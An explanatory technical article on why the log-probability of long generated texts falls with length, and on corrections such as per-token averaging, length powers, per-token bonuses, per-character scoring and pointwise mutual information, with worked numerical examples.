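# Length bias in the log-probabilities of long generated texts, and correcting for it

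## What the log-probability of a text measures and why it falls with length

A language model's score for a text has length bias when it depends on the text's length in a way that the quality being measured does not. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and its predictions can be used to compute the probability it gives to a whole answer, essay or translation. People use this probability to rank candidate answers, estimate the model's confidence, compute training rewards, and approximate human preferences. In all of these uses, the probability of almost any long text is extremely close to zero, and a long text usually scores below a short one regardless of quality. Many practitioners respond by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length. Whether that helps depends on what causes the length effect.

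### From next-token probabilities to the score of a text

The pieces are tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The chain rule of probability turns the separate predictions into a probability for the whole text. If x is the prompt and the text consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

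P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The rule is exact. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from a model of restaurant queries. For the four-word sentence "I want English food", the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is 0.000031, or about three in a hundred thousand. Their model uses only the previous word to predict the next, while a modern one uses all the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same.

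The product has five factors for a four-word sentence because the last factor, 0.68, is the probability that the sentence stops after "food". Language models represent stopping with a special end-of-text token, which they predict like any other token. Without it, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the probabilities of all sentences of a given length would add up to 1, and there would be a separate distribution for every length. Comparing the probabilities of a short text and a long one only makes sense because the end token puts texts of all lengths into a single distribution.

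Longer texts usually have lower log-probabilities, but not always. Adding a token to an unfinished text can never raise its probability, because it multiplies that probability by a factor of at most 1. The probability of a finished text also includes the probability of the end token, so a longer finished text can be more probable than a shorter one. For example, "Thank you" is a more probable complete message than "Thank", because a model will rarely produce the end token after the first word.

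Four quantities follow from the product, and the rest of the subject turns on the differences between them:

- The **raw probability** is the product itself.
- The **summed log-probability** is its logarithm, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
- The **average log-probability** is the sum divided by the number of tokens.
- **Perplexity** is the exponential of minus the average log-probability. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

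Some authors use base-2 logarithms and count in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits, and perplexity comes out the same either way.

A model can score text it did not generate. In forced scoring, also called teacher forcing, the model is given a finished text, and the probability it assigns to the actual next token is recorded at each position. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, did this with the open model Llama 3.1 8B on a magazine article, text from ChatGPT and passages from famous novels. To save computation, they kept only the 100 most likely tokens at each position. If the actual next token was not among them, they substituted it for the least likely one. Without this substitution they could not have scored the text, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

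### Five hundred tokens at one nat each

If the tokens of a text have an average log-probability of −1 nat, the geometric mean of their probabilities is e⁻¹, or about 37%, which makes the text fairly predictable.

| Tokens | Summed log-probability | Raw probability | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 0.007 | −1 | 2.7 |
| 50 | −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −1 | 2.7 |
| 500 | −500 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | −1 | 2.7 |
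| 1,000 | −1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | −1 | 2.7 |

Measured rates, like the round figure of one nat per token, give a very small probability for a 500-token text, which is a page or less of English. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated how many plausible next tokens a model has on average at each step, which they call the branching factor. Its natural logarithm is a rate in nats per token. On a story-writing task, one base model had a branching factor of 4.05, or 1.40 nats. After further training on example answers and human preferences, it had 2.17, or 0.77 nats. On science and mathematics exam questions, sampled at a lower temperature, six models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, or 0.21 to 0.30 nats. At those rates, a 500-token text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁴ for the base model's stories, 10⁻¹⁶⁸ for the tuned model's stories, and between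 10⁻⁶⁵ and 10⁻⁴⁵ for the exam answers. Yang and colleagues cut off the least likely tokens before sampling; without this cutoff, the probabilities would be somewhat smaller.

Probabilities this small can underflow, which means that a computer rounds them to zero. The smallest positive value that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and for a 64-bit number it is about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴. A computer that multiplies token probabilities directly will therefore round the product to zero once the negative log-probability passes roughly 103 nats in 32-bit arithmetic or roughly 745 nats in 64-bit arithmetic. At one nat per token, the probability of the 500-token text underflows in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit, and that of the 1,000-token text underflows in both. Two texts whose probabilities have both underflowed can't be ranked, because both values are zero.

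Logarithms remove this problem. Any computer can easily store the sum −500, and Jurafsky and Martin describe storing and adding log-probabilities as universal practice. But taking logarithms preserves the order of the probabilities. The 500-token text is still 450 nats below the 50-token text, and ranking by the sum puts it last, just as ranking by the product would.

### Why an ordinary long text is so improbable

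A probability of 10⁻²¹⁷ sounds like a verdict on the text, and it is mostly a count of the alternatives. The quantity that connects the two is entropy, the average surprise of a random draw. For a single next-token distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. If the entropy is about 1 nat at every step, then after 500 steps there are roughly e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, texts that the model might plausibly have produced, each with a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. Information theorists call this collection the typical set. It takes up nearly all of the probability, although its members are individually negligible and although it is a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

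The single likeliest outcome can lie outside the typical set. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The likeliest sequence is all heads, with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, some 3.5 billion times lower, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so one of them comes up 13% of the time. Sequences with between five and fifteen tails account for about 94% of all outcomes. Although all heads is the best single guess, someone who saw it would have good reason to suspect a different coin. Its average log-probability is −0.105 nats per toss, while typical sequences average about −0.325, the negative of the coin's entropy.

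Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give the same example in words. They consider a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. The most likely output has no errors, but samples have ten on average, and only about three in 100,000 have none. (The paper mistakenly gives this last probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.)

The textbook typical-set result for coins assumes independent tosses. Tokens are not independent, but Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version that does not need that assumption. As a text sampled from a model grows longer, the gap between its negative average log-probability and the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along the text shrinks to zero, with probability approaching 1. The proof requires only that non-zero token probabilities stay above some floor. They checked the result on GPT-2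 and Llama 3.1 8B, with texts of up to 10,240 tokens, and the two quantities stayed close in every run they showed. This held even for some of the longest samples that were repetitive and ungrammatical, so a text can have the log-probability expected from the model and still be bad.

The theorem covers text that the model itself sampled. Under forced scoring, the magazine article and the ChatGPT text were both several standard deviations less probable for Llama than its own entropy would predict. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was more probable than predicted. Llama had evidently memorised it, since the average entropy was 0.11 bits per token and the model gave the correct next token a probability of around 99%. Mudireddy and colleagues estimate that a freely sampled text would still diverge from the original after about 100 tokens, so even a nearly memorised passage has a low raw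 probability if it is long enough.

The sum also becomes more variable as texts get longer. Suppose that each token's log-probability varies independently around its mean, with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Variances add, so over 500 tokens the variance of the sum is 500 × 4 = 2,000, and the standard deviation is about 45 nats. That is a factor of e⁴⁵, or about 10¹⁹, in raw probability. Two equally ordinary samples of the same length from the same model can easily differ by that much. Mudireddy and colleagues show that the variances add even when tokens are dependent, because the deviations of successive tokens from their expected values are still uncorrelated.

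The mean of the summed log-probability grows in proportion to length, but its spread grows only with the square root of length, so the spread of the per-token average shrinks. For a 500-token text, the spread of 45 nats in the sum becomes 0.09 nats per token in the average. Yang and colleagues observed this narrowing in samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the standard deviation of the average fell steeply within the first ten tokens. A 45-nat gap between the sums may therefore be noise if both texts are long, but it almost never is if both are short. Interpreting such a gap as a difference in quality requires knowing the lengths of the texts, even when they are equal.

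### A right answer to a narrow question

The raw probability of a text is an exact measure of how often sampling from the model with a given prompt will produce that sequence of tokens. Temperature and truncation settings change the distribution, so when they are used, the probability must be computed from the changed distribution. A particular 5-token reply at one nat per token will appear about 10²¹⁵ times as often as a particular 500-token reply at the same rate, and comparing their frequencies this way involves no bias that needs correcting.

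The bias appears when someone uses the log-probability as a proxy for a quality that does not itself fall with length, such as correctness. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that treat the probability of an answer as a sign that it is correct, and names the probability's tendency to fall with length as a key problem. A wrong one-word answer can outscore a right three-sentence answer by dozens of nats. Software that reports the raw probability as a confidence score has the same problem. The documentation for one such score, CVS Health's *Sequence Probability*, gives its range as 0 to 1 and warns that it is "typically very small for longer sequences". A user who accepted only answers above 0.5 would reject nearly everything, because even at 0.2 nats per token, the low end of the exam figures above, a text drops below 0.5 at its fourth token.

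Dividing a text's log-probability by its length gives a score that no longer measures how likely the model is to generate that text. The exponential of the average log-probability looks like a probability, but, as Bakman and colleagues note, it does not correspond to an actual distribution over texts. The score therefore has to be judged by how well it tracks the quality of interest.

### Multiplication, stopping errors and competing wordings

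The literature uses "length bias" for at least three effects, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The effect described so far comes from multiplying probabilities, so even a perfect model would show it. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate its size with a model that exactly learns a training distribution in which some examples are junk, drawn from ten possible bad outputs. If an input has 20 equally good translations, a good translation remains the most likely output as long as less than a third of the data is junk. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each one is so improbable that a junk rate of 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough to make a bad output the most likely. Almost every sample from that model would still be a good abstract.

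Their experiments fit this picture. They used exact search to find the most likely output of several models, and it was often the empty text. This happened for 57.7% of sentences with a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions with the base LLaMA-7B. For two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to answer users, the figures were 16% and 7.7% of the instructions. When the source sentence was longer, the translation model gave the empty text a lower probability, as it should, but the empty text was the most likely output more often because the probability of each full translation fell even faster.

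A model can also be mistaken about when a text should end. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute short translations to this mistake. The end token contributes the last factor to a text's probability, so if the model overestimates that token's probability early on, no later factor can compensate. In one of their examples, the empty translation has a score of −10.1. A full translation scores higher only if the log-probabilities of all its tokens sum to more than −10.1 nats, so the model must in effect get this total right before the first word. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, had earlier argued that models with finite data and parameters separate correct sequences from incorrect ones by too small a margin, and that this causes length bias.

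Researchers disagree about how much of the observed brevity is the model's error. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) compared human translations with random samples from translation models and with the output of beam search, which searches for high-probability texts by keeping only the best few partial texts at each step. The samples matched the human lengths reasonably well, but the beam search outputs were usually too short. They conclude that the models had learned the lengths of translations and that the brevity results largely from searching for the most probable text.

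This is good evidence against a large error in stopping, but weak evidence against a small one. A score of −10.1, as a natural logarithm, corresponds to a probability of about one in 24,000. An empty translation with that probability is too rare to show up in a comparison of average lengths, yet in Murray and Chiang's example it outranks the correct translation. That probability may not even be an error, since a large collection of scraped sentence pairs may well contain blanks at about that rate. The arithmetic explanation is therefore enough to account for why the most likely outputs are short. Stopping errors make the problem worse, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

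The last effect arises because a model assigns probability to strings, while people usually care about what the strings mean. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) compute this sum from samples in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. Each wording gets only a share of that probability, an effect that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in the title of *Surface Form Competition*. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which leaves little for the listed answer "whirlpool bath". The effect can occur without a difference in length. For example, "U.S. of A." can score lower than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America because few people write it that way. Length makes the effect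 worse. A sentence with ten places where two phrasings are equally likely has 1,024 versions, and the log-probability of each version is about 7 nats lower than that of the meaning they share.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) bounds how much probability the listed answers lose to their synonyms. This loss is the total probability of all the answers' synonyms, excluding the listed strings themselves, and it cannot exceed the probability outside the list. If the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, reassigning it cannot change which answer wins. For example, if one option has probability 0.5, another has 0.3 and strings outside the list have 0.1, the first option stays ahead. One-word options can meet this condition. Options of twenty tokens at one nat per token cannot, because each has a probability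 of around 10⁻⁹ and nearly all the probability lies outside the list.

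## Ways to correct a score for length

Engineers building the first neural translation systems found that length bias made the translations too short. Many of the corrections that people now apply to language models began as attempts to fix this.

### Short translations and wide beams

The simplest correction is to rank candidate translations by their average log-probability instead of the sum. Murray and Chiang trace the idea to work on recognising chords in audio recordings. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes it as the most widely used method because it has no setting to tune.

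Google's engineers began with the average too. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, report that they first divided the log-probability by the length and then did better by dividing by the length to a power α. With α = 0 the score is the plain sum, and with α = 1 it is the average. Values of 0.6 to 0.7 usually worked best on held-out sentences. For a text of n tokens, they finally settled on the divisor

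(5 + n)^α / (5 + 1)^α

which grows more slowly than n^α when texts are short. They also added a coverage penalty, a separate term that lowers the score of a translation that seems to leave source words untranslated.

Their English–French results are in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Without either correction, the system scored 30.3. The length divisor alone raised this to at most 31.2, and the coverage penalty alone to 31.4. No combination did better than 31.4, and with both at full strength BLEU fell to 27.2. This suggests that the length divisor had mostly been a rough way to penalise missing content, which the coverage penalty measures more directly. After further training that rewarded the model for the quality of whole translations, the two corrections together added only 0.2 points.

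Another correction adds a fixed bonus γ for every token. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* recounts that Baidu's engineers had borrowed it from older, non-neural systems. Murray and Chiang introduced a quick way to tune γ. They repeatedly translated about a thousand held-out sentences, raising γ when the output was shorter than the human translations and lowering it when the output was longer. They then tested the corrections with wide beams. A wider beam keeps more candidates at each step, so it should find better translations. In their Russian–English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 candidates instead cut the uncorrected BLEU from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step, before it can become the highest-scoring candidate. In one of their examples, the empty translation ranked 622nd at that step, so only a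 very wide beam would keep it.

Both corrections repaired most of the damage. At a beam of 1,000, the bonus gave a BLEU of 25.7 and the average gave 25.3. But on German–English, the average was ahead by 0.3 to 0.4 points. On English–French, where the uncorrected translations were already slightly too long at a beam of 10, both corrections lowered BLEU a little.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with an exact search. It follows each possible translation in turn and abandons it once its log-probability drops below that of the best complete translation found so far. Further tokens can only lower the log-probability, so the search is certain to find the most probable translation. That translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English–German test sentences, and almost always empty for source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Exact search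 scored 2.1 BLEU, against 30.3 for a beam of 10, so the ordinary system worked only because its search missed the most probable translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne also searched exactly for the translation with the highest average log-probability, using about half of the test set to limit the computation. Compared with exact search on the summed log-probability, BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, and the translations went from 74% to 103% of the reference length. But beam search with a beam of 10 and no correction scored 37.0 on the same sentences. They conclude that using the average gets the length roughly right without fixing the model, and that corrections of this kind lack "any justification from a probabilistic perspective". Their search covered only a limited range of lengths, such as up to 1.2 times the length of the source sentence, so it doesn't show which translations would have the highest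 average without an upper limit on length.

Part of the brevity comes from training. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows that label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to spread a small share of its probability over the whole vocabulary, acts as a hidden length penalty and puts a fixed ceiling on the length of translations. A rough calculation makes the ceiling plausible. With a share of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a perfectly trained model gives even an obvious token a probability of only about 0.9, which lowers the score by 0.105 nats. It also gives the end token a probability of at least 0.1/32,000 at every step, so the empty translation scores at least −12.7. Any translation of more than about 120 tokens then scores below the empty one, even if every token is obvious. Correcting for label smoothing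 during translation raised BLEU by up to 0.3 points with a beam of 4 and up to 2.8 with a beam of 200. When a stopping error has a known source, removing the source is better than adjusting the score afterwards.

### Three candidates, three winners

Suppose a model scores three candidate answers. A has 4 tokens and a summed log-probability of −4, B has 10 tokens and −7, and C has 25 tokens and −15. Some corrections also use the candidates' character counts, which are 20, 50 and 80, and their summed log-probabilities without the prompt, which are −9, −16 and −22. In the table, S is the sum and n is the number of tokens.

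| Score | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, S | −4 | −7 | −15 | A |
| Average, S / n | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.60 | C |
| Power, S / n^0.7 | −1.52 | −1.40 | −1.58 | B |
| Google's divisor, α = 0.7 | −3.01 | −3.69 | −4.86 | A |
| Bonus, S + 0.45n | −2.20 | −2.50 | −3.75 | A |
| Bonus, S + 0.52n | −1.92 | −1.80 | −2.00 | B |
| Bonus, S + 0.60n | −1.60 | −1.00 | 0.00 | C |
| Per character, S / characters | −0.200 | −0.140 | −0.188 | B |
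| S minus the sum without the prompt | 5 | 9 | 7 | B |

Every row uses the same model and texts, but each candidate ranks first under at least one score used in practice, so the choice of correction can determine which candidate comes out on top.

Small changes in a setting can also change which text scores higher. With the plain power, B leads only when α is between 0.61 and 0.83. Wu and colleagues found α between 0.6 and 0.7 best, but the two ends of that range give different winners. With Google's final divisor, A leads for every α from 0 to 1, because the added 5 weakens the correction for texts this short. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) applies that divisor to language-model outputs on all its tasks, with α fixed at 0.6. The bonus favours B only between 0.50 and 0.53 nats per token. Murray and Chiang's tuned bonuses ranged from 0.35 to 1.20, and none fell in that interval.

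Researchers who try several corrections and report the best result are partly choosing that result. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, guards against this by fixing one correction for each dataset in advance. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) largely follows OLMES. It uses no correction on one test, divides the score by the number of characters on five, and subtracts the answer's score without the question on three.

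### Dividing by the number of tokens

The average log-probability per token is a fair score if equally good texts lose log-probability at the same rate per token, whatever their length. It needs no tuning and no extra run of the model. It is especially effective against empty outputs. If the end token counts towards the length, an empty translation has a length of one, so a sum of −10.1 gives an average of −10.1, far below that of any sensible sentence. The assumption of an equal rate fails when longer texts contain a larger share of easily predicted tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the inflated averages of some multi-token labels this way.

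The average is also the logarithm of a geometric mean. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's answers, writes its length-normalised probability as

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = exp(S / n)

where the p's are the probabilities of the individual tokens. For candidate C this is e^(−0.6), or 0.55. That is a typical probability for one token of C. The probability of C itself is e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million, and the model does not give a probability of 0.55 to any event that corresponds to C.

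The geometric means of the token probabilities do not add up to 1 across all possible texts. A model that always writes ten tokens, choosing each from two equally likely ones, has 1,024 possible texts. Each text has a probability of 1/1,024, and these add up to 1. Each text has a geometric mean of 1/2, and these add up to 512. So a score of 0.55 can be useful for ranking, but it can't be used as a probability in Bayes' rule, and it does not mean that the answer has a 55% chance of being right.

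### Powers and bonuses

Dividing by n^α assumes that the log-probability of equally good texts falls in proportion to n^α. With α = 0.7, doubling the length multiplies the divisor by 1.62, so a 20-token text would tie with B if its sum were −11.4. For text sampled from a model at a steady entropy, the sum falls in direct proportion to length, so a power below 1 is a practical compromise rather than a description of how log-probability behaves. The user has to tune α on examples with known good answers. Murray and Chiang's tuning procedure did not work for α in Google's divisor, because it drove α towards infinity.

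The bonus adds γ nats per token, on the assumption that each token of a good text lowers the log-probability by about that much. A token raises the score if its probability is above e^(−γ), which is 59% at γ = 0.52. The score of a text that falls into a loop of nearly certain tokens can therefore grow without limit. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* reviews a variant that applies the bonus only up to a predicted length, which is the length of the source sentence times the usual ratio of target words to source words. This suits translation, where the source is a good guide to the length of the output, unlike a request for an essay or an explanation.

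Like α, the bonus needs tuning, and the right value does not transfer well between systems. Murray and Chiang's French–English and English–French systems had the same design and training data, but the tuned bonus was between 0.97 and 1.20 for one and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the other, depending on the beam size. γ can also be estimated by regressing log-probability on length.

The bonus is easier to justify than the average in one respect, because it can be interpreted as a prior on length and the average has no comparable interpretation. Adding γn to a text's log-probability multiplies its probability by e^(γn). If these products have a finite sum over all texts, dividing each by that sum gives a proper distribution, shifted towards longer texts.

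A correction can remove the trend in scores with length and still let length strongly influence which candidate wins, because the random variation in scores also depends on length. Suppose again that each token's log-probability varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The average then has a standard deviation of 1 nat for a 4-token text and 0.1 nats for a 400-token text. The sum with exactly the right bonus per token has standard deviations of 4 and 40 nats. Among many equally good candidates, the highest average will therefore tend to belong to a short text, and the highest sum with a bonus to a long one.

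### Tokens, characters and bytes

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same sentence the same log-probability, −18 nats, but one tokenizer divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 18. The averages per token are −1.5 and −1.0 nats, so the second model looks much better, although both predict the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, which is −0.2 nats per character if the sentence has 90 characters.

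A text's log-probability can also be divided by its length in characters or in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Unlike the number of tokens, these lengths don't depend on the tokenizer. For this reason, the research group EleutherAI reports a per-byte score instead of a per-token average in its widely used evaluation software. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same remedy for perplexity, using bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability in base 2 divided by the number of bytes.

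*Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), which proposes a new way of building tokenizers, shows how much the unit of length can matter. Its tokenizer lowered test perplexity by 12.3% compared with a standard one, but lowered bits per character by only 0.9%. The drop in perplexity is larger partly because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which fell by only 2.3%. More than half of that 2.3% came from dividing the text into more tokens.

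Tokenizers can also affect how candidates from a single model rank. In the three-candidate example, tokens average 5 characters in A and B but only 3.2 in C, as might happen if C were full of unusual names that the tokenizer breaks into pieces. The extra tokens increase the number C's log-probability is divided by, which helps C win on the per-token average. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes that advantage, and B wins.

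Dividing by the number of characters assumes that each character of a good text lowers the log-probability by about the same amount, which can be badly wrong for short answers. *OLMES* notes that on a set of yes-or-no questions, some models score slightly higher with the character correction merely because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". If both answers have a probability of 0.4 and the leading space counts, "yes" scores −0.23 per character and "no" scores −0.31. Both answers are single tokens, so there was no length bias to correct. For longer answers, dividing by characters is not always better than the per-token average either. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that it often ranked answers better on two tests of everyday reasoning, but that models trained to output the label of the right answer often did better with the per-token average.

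Bytes and characters are nearly interchangeable in English but not in other languages. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four, as *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) explains. Dividing by bytes therefore gives a Russian answer a divisor about twice its number of letters. Counting characters avoids this, but it gives a Chinese answer a smaller divisor than an English answer with the same content, because Chinese needs fewer characters.

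Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) say in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although Biderman and colleagues call it tokenizer-agnostic. They tested this with untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For such a model, bits per byte equals the number of tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens and raises the logarithm, but the two changes do not cancel out. On English web text, the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, even though none of the models had learned anything.

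The two positions are compatible. If two models give a text the same total log-probability, dividing by the text's length in bytes gives them the same score, as it should. But the tokenizer also affects the total, and no choice of divisor removes that effect. The objection therefore matters when comparing models with different tokenizers, and much less when ranking candidates from one model.

The divisor can measure how much choice there was at each token instead of counting tokens. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that recommend products by generating a title token by token from a fixed catalogue. Summing the log-probabilities favoured short titles, and dividing the sum by a power of the length favoured long ones. The researchers instead scored each title by the weighted average of its tokens' log-probabilities, weighting each token by the base-2 logarithm of the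 number of valid options at that position. A token that is the only valid option has a weight of zero. On a dataset of toys, this step raised a standard measure of ranking accuracy from 0.0130 to 0.0195. The method requires a closed list of possible outputs, which free text does not have.

### Subtracting the score without the prompt

Another correction compares a text with itself. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the log-probability of the text given the prompt minus its log-probability without the prompt:

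PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

The difference log p(y | x) − log p(y) measures how much the prompt x raises the probability of the text y. If y is improbable because it is long or contains rare words, both terms are low, and subtracting one from the other largely removes the effect. In the three-candidate example, C is fairly predictable even without the prompt, so it gains only 7 nats, while B gains 9. If A contained a rare name and scored −15 without the prompt instead of −9, it would gain 11 nats and rank first, with no change in its length.

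PMI can work partly because its formula is symmetric. It also equals log P(x | y) − log P(x), and the prompt x is the same for every answer. Ranking answers by PMI is therefore the same as ranking them by how probable they would make the prompt, so differences in the answers' length no longer directly affect the ranking. Holtzman and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-3 and the prompt "The bar closed because". Two good explanations, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM", had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. When they reversed the order and measured the log-probability that the bar closed given each explanation, it was about −12 for both.

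PMI assumes that the score without the prompt captures everything irrelevant about the wording, and that score is hard to estimate. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(y) vary wildly because the models are not trained to score isolated fragments. They therefore kept a short piece of the prompt, such as "because" or "the answer is:", to indicate what kind of text to expect. The choice of that piece can also change the ranking. The correction requires an extra run of the model for each candidate, which is why *OLMES* limits it to datasets with a strong reason to use it. Because PMI is symmetric, an answer that makes the question very probable by repeating it can also score well without answering it.

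PMI is also related to the per-token bonus. If every text's log-probability without the prompt were exactly −c nats per token, subtracting it would be the same as adding a bonus of c per token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the average may work for a similar reason, because common tokenizers produce tokens of roughly equal frequency and a text's length therefore roughly indicates how improbable it is. The average divides by length, while PMI subtracts the log-probability without the prompt, so the two can still rank candidates differently.

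## Why the per-token average can favour long text

The per-token average can favour long texts, because later tokens are often easier to predict than earlier ones. People usually adopt the average because the sum of log-probabilities favours short texts. *LUMOS*, for example, uses it to reduce bias towards either shorter or longer answers.

### When an added passage raises the average

Suppose a text has n tokens and a summed log-probability of S, and someone appends a passage of m tokens whose log-probabilities sum to T. The new average is

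(S + T) / (n + m)

The new average, (S + T)/(n + m), is a weighted mean of the old average, S/n, and the added passage's average, T/m. The passage therefore raises the average exactly when T/m is greater than S/n, whether or not it adds anything useful.

Boilerplate can raise a text's average log-probability per token, while informative detail can lower it. For example, a text might have 20 tokens that average −1.0 nats, followed by 20 tokens of boilerplate that average −0.1. The boilerplate lowers the sum from −20 to −22, making the longer text about seven times less probable, but raises the average from −1.0 to −0.55. With 180 tokens of the same boilerplate, the average would rise to −0.19. Adding a five-token fact, such as an unusual name, at −3 nats per token instead of the boilerplate would lower the average to −1.4.

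Adding the passage to a finished text also moves the end token, so T should include any change in that token's log-probability. A closing phrase such as "I hope this helps" probably makes the end token easier to predict, which raises the average a little more.

Most other corrections also raise a text's score when the same boilerplate is added. Dividing by n^α does so for any α above 0.14. A per-token bonus does so for any γ above 0.1 nats, which includes every value Murray and Chiang obtained by tuning. PMI is an exception if the boilerplate is equally predictable with and without the prompt, because both of its terms then fall by 2 nats and their difference stays the same.

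### Why later tokens are easier to predict

Later tokens have more text before them, and language models use it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured this with four models on English web pages. The average log-probability per character kept rising out to about 10,000 characters of context. For each model, the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, so the rise can't come from long texts being easier to predict. As the context grew, the models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty. This accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, and a slow improvement on the other tokens accounted for the rest. Poetry was harder to predict, and its average log-probability seemed to level off.

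Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, separated the effect of context from that of position. They chose 32-token passages from 500 books and 500 scientific papers, and had four models score the same passages with increasing amounts of preceding text. The passages became more predictable with every doubling of the context, over about twelve doublings. Each gain was roughly four-fifths of the one before.

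This effect is probably modest when someone ranks answers to a single prompt, because the prompt already supplies context. If a 2,000-character prompt precedes a 500-character answer, the last token has only about 25% more context than the first. Lufkin and colleagues also found that the differences in score between passages were many times larger than the effect of context on any one passage's score.

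Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces can have a much larger effect on the average, especially in short texts. A word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities, so no piece can be less probable than the whole word. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) makes a similar point about words split in two. The later pieces are often nearly certain, since few words begin with the same first piece.

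Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found this problem when they tested whether small models prefer the correct form of a verb. For some verbs, the tokenizer kept the plural form, such as "admire", as one token but split the singular form, "admires", into two. When scores were averaged per token, the two-token form always scored higher after the early stages of training, even when the subject was plural. They conclude that averaging corrects too strongly for length.

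Averaging over two tokens halves the log-probability, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability. If the single token "admire" has a probability of 5%, the two-token "admires" scores higher whenever its probability is above 0.25%, so it can score higher while being almost twenty times less probable. The same over-correction can favour multi-token answers in benchmarks.

Repetition is also easy to predict. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), text made by choosing the most probable token at every step is flat, repetitive and prone to loops. Once a text is in a loop, each repeat barely lowers the total log-probability and pulls the per-token average towards zero, so training that rewards the average can teach a model to pad its answers.

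Stock phrases sometimes help short answers instead. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* that models give high probabilities to common openings such as "To solve this problem". Such an opening makes up a larger share of a short answer than of a long one, so it raises the short answer's average more.

### The rise within an answer and within a sentence

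Shi and colleagues measured how log-probability changes over the course of an answer. They had Qwen-2.5-3B generate 100 answers to each of 1,500 mathematics, science and reasoning problems. After about the 20th token, the average log-probability rose by around 0.15 for every 10 tokens. It also rose within sentences, by about 0.08 for every 5 tokens.

The log-probability can't keep rising this steeply over the whole answer, because it can't exceed zero. Starting from −1 at the 20th token, it would reach zero before the 90th. The measurement also pools answers of different lengths, so only long answers contribute to the late positions. If long answers are more predictable for some other reason, that accounts for part of the rise. Scheibner and colleagues used texts of equal length, which avoids this problem, but people wrote those texts, and a model's own answers may behave differently.

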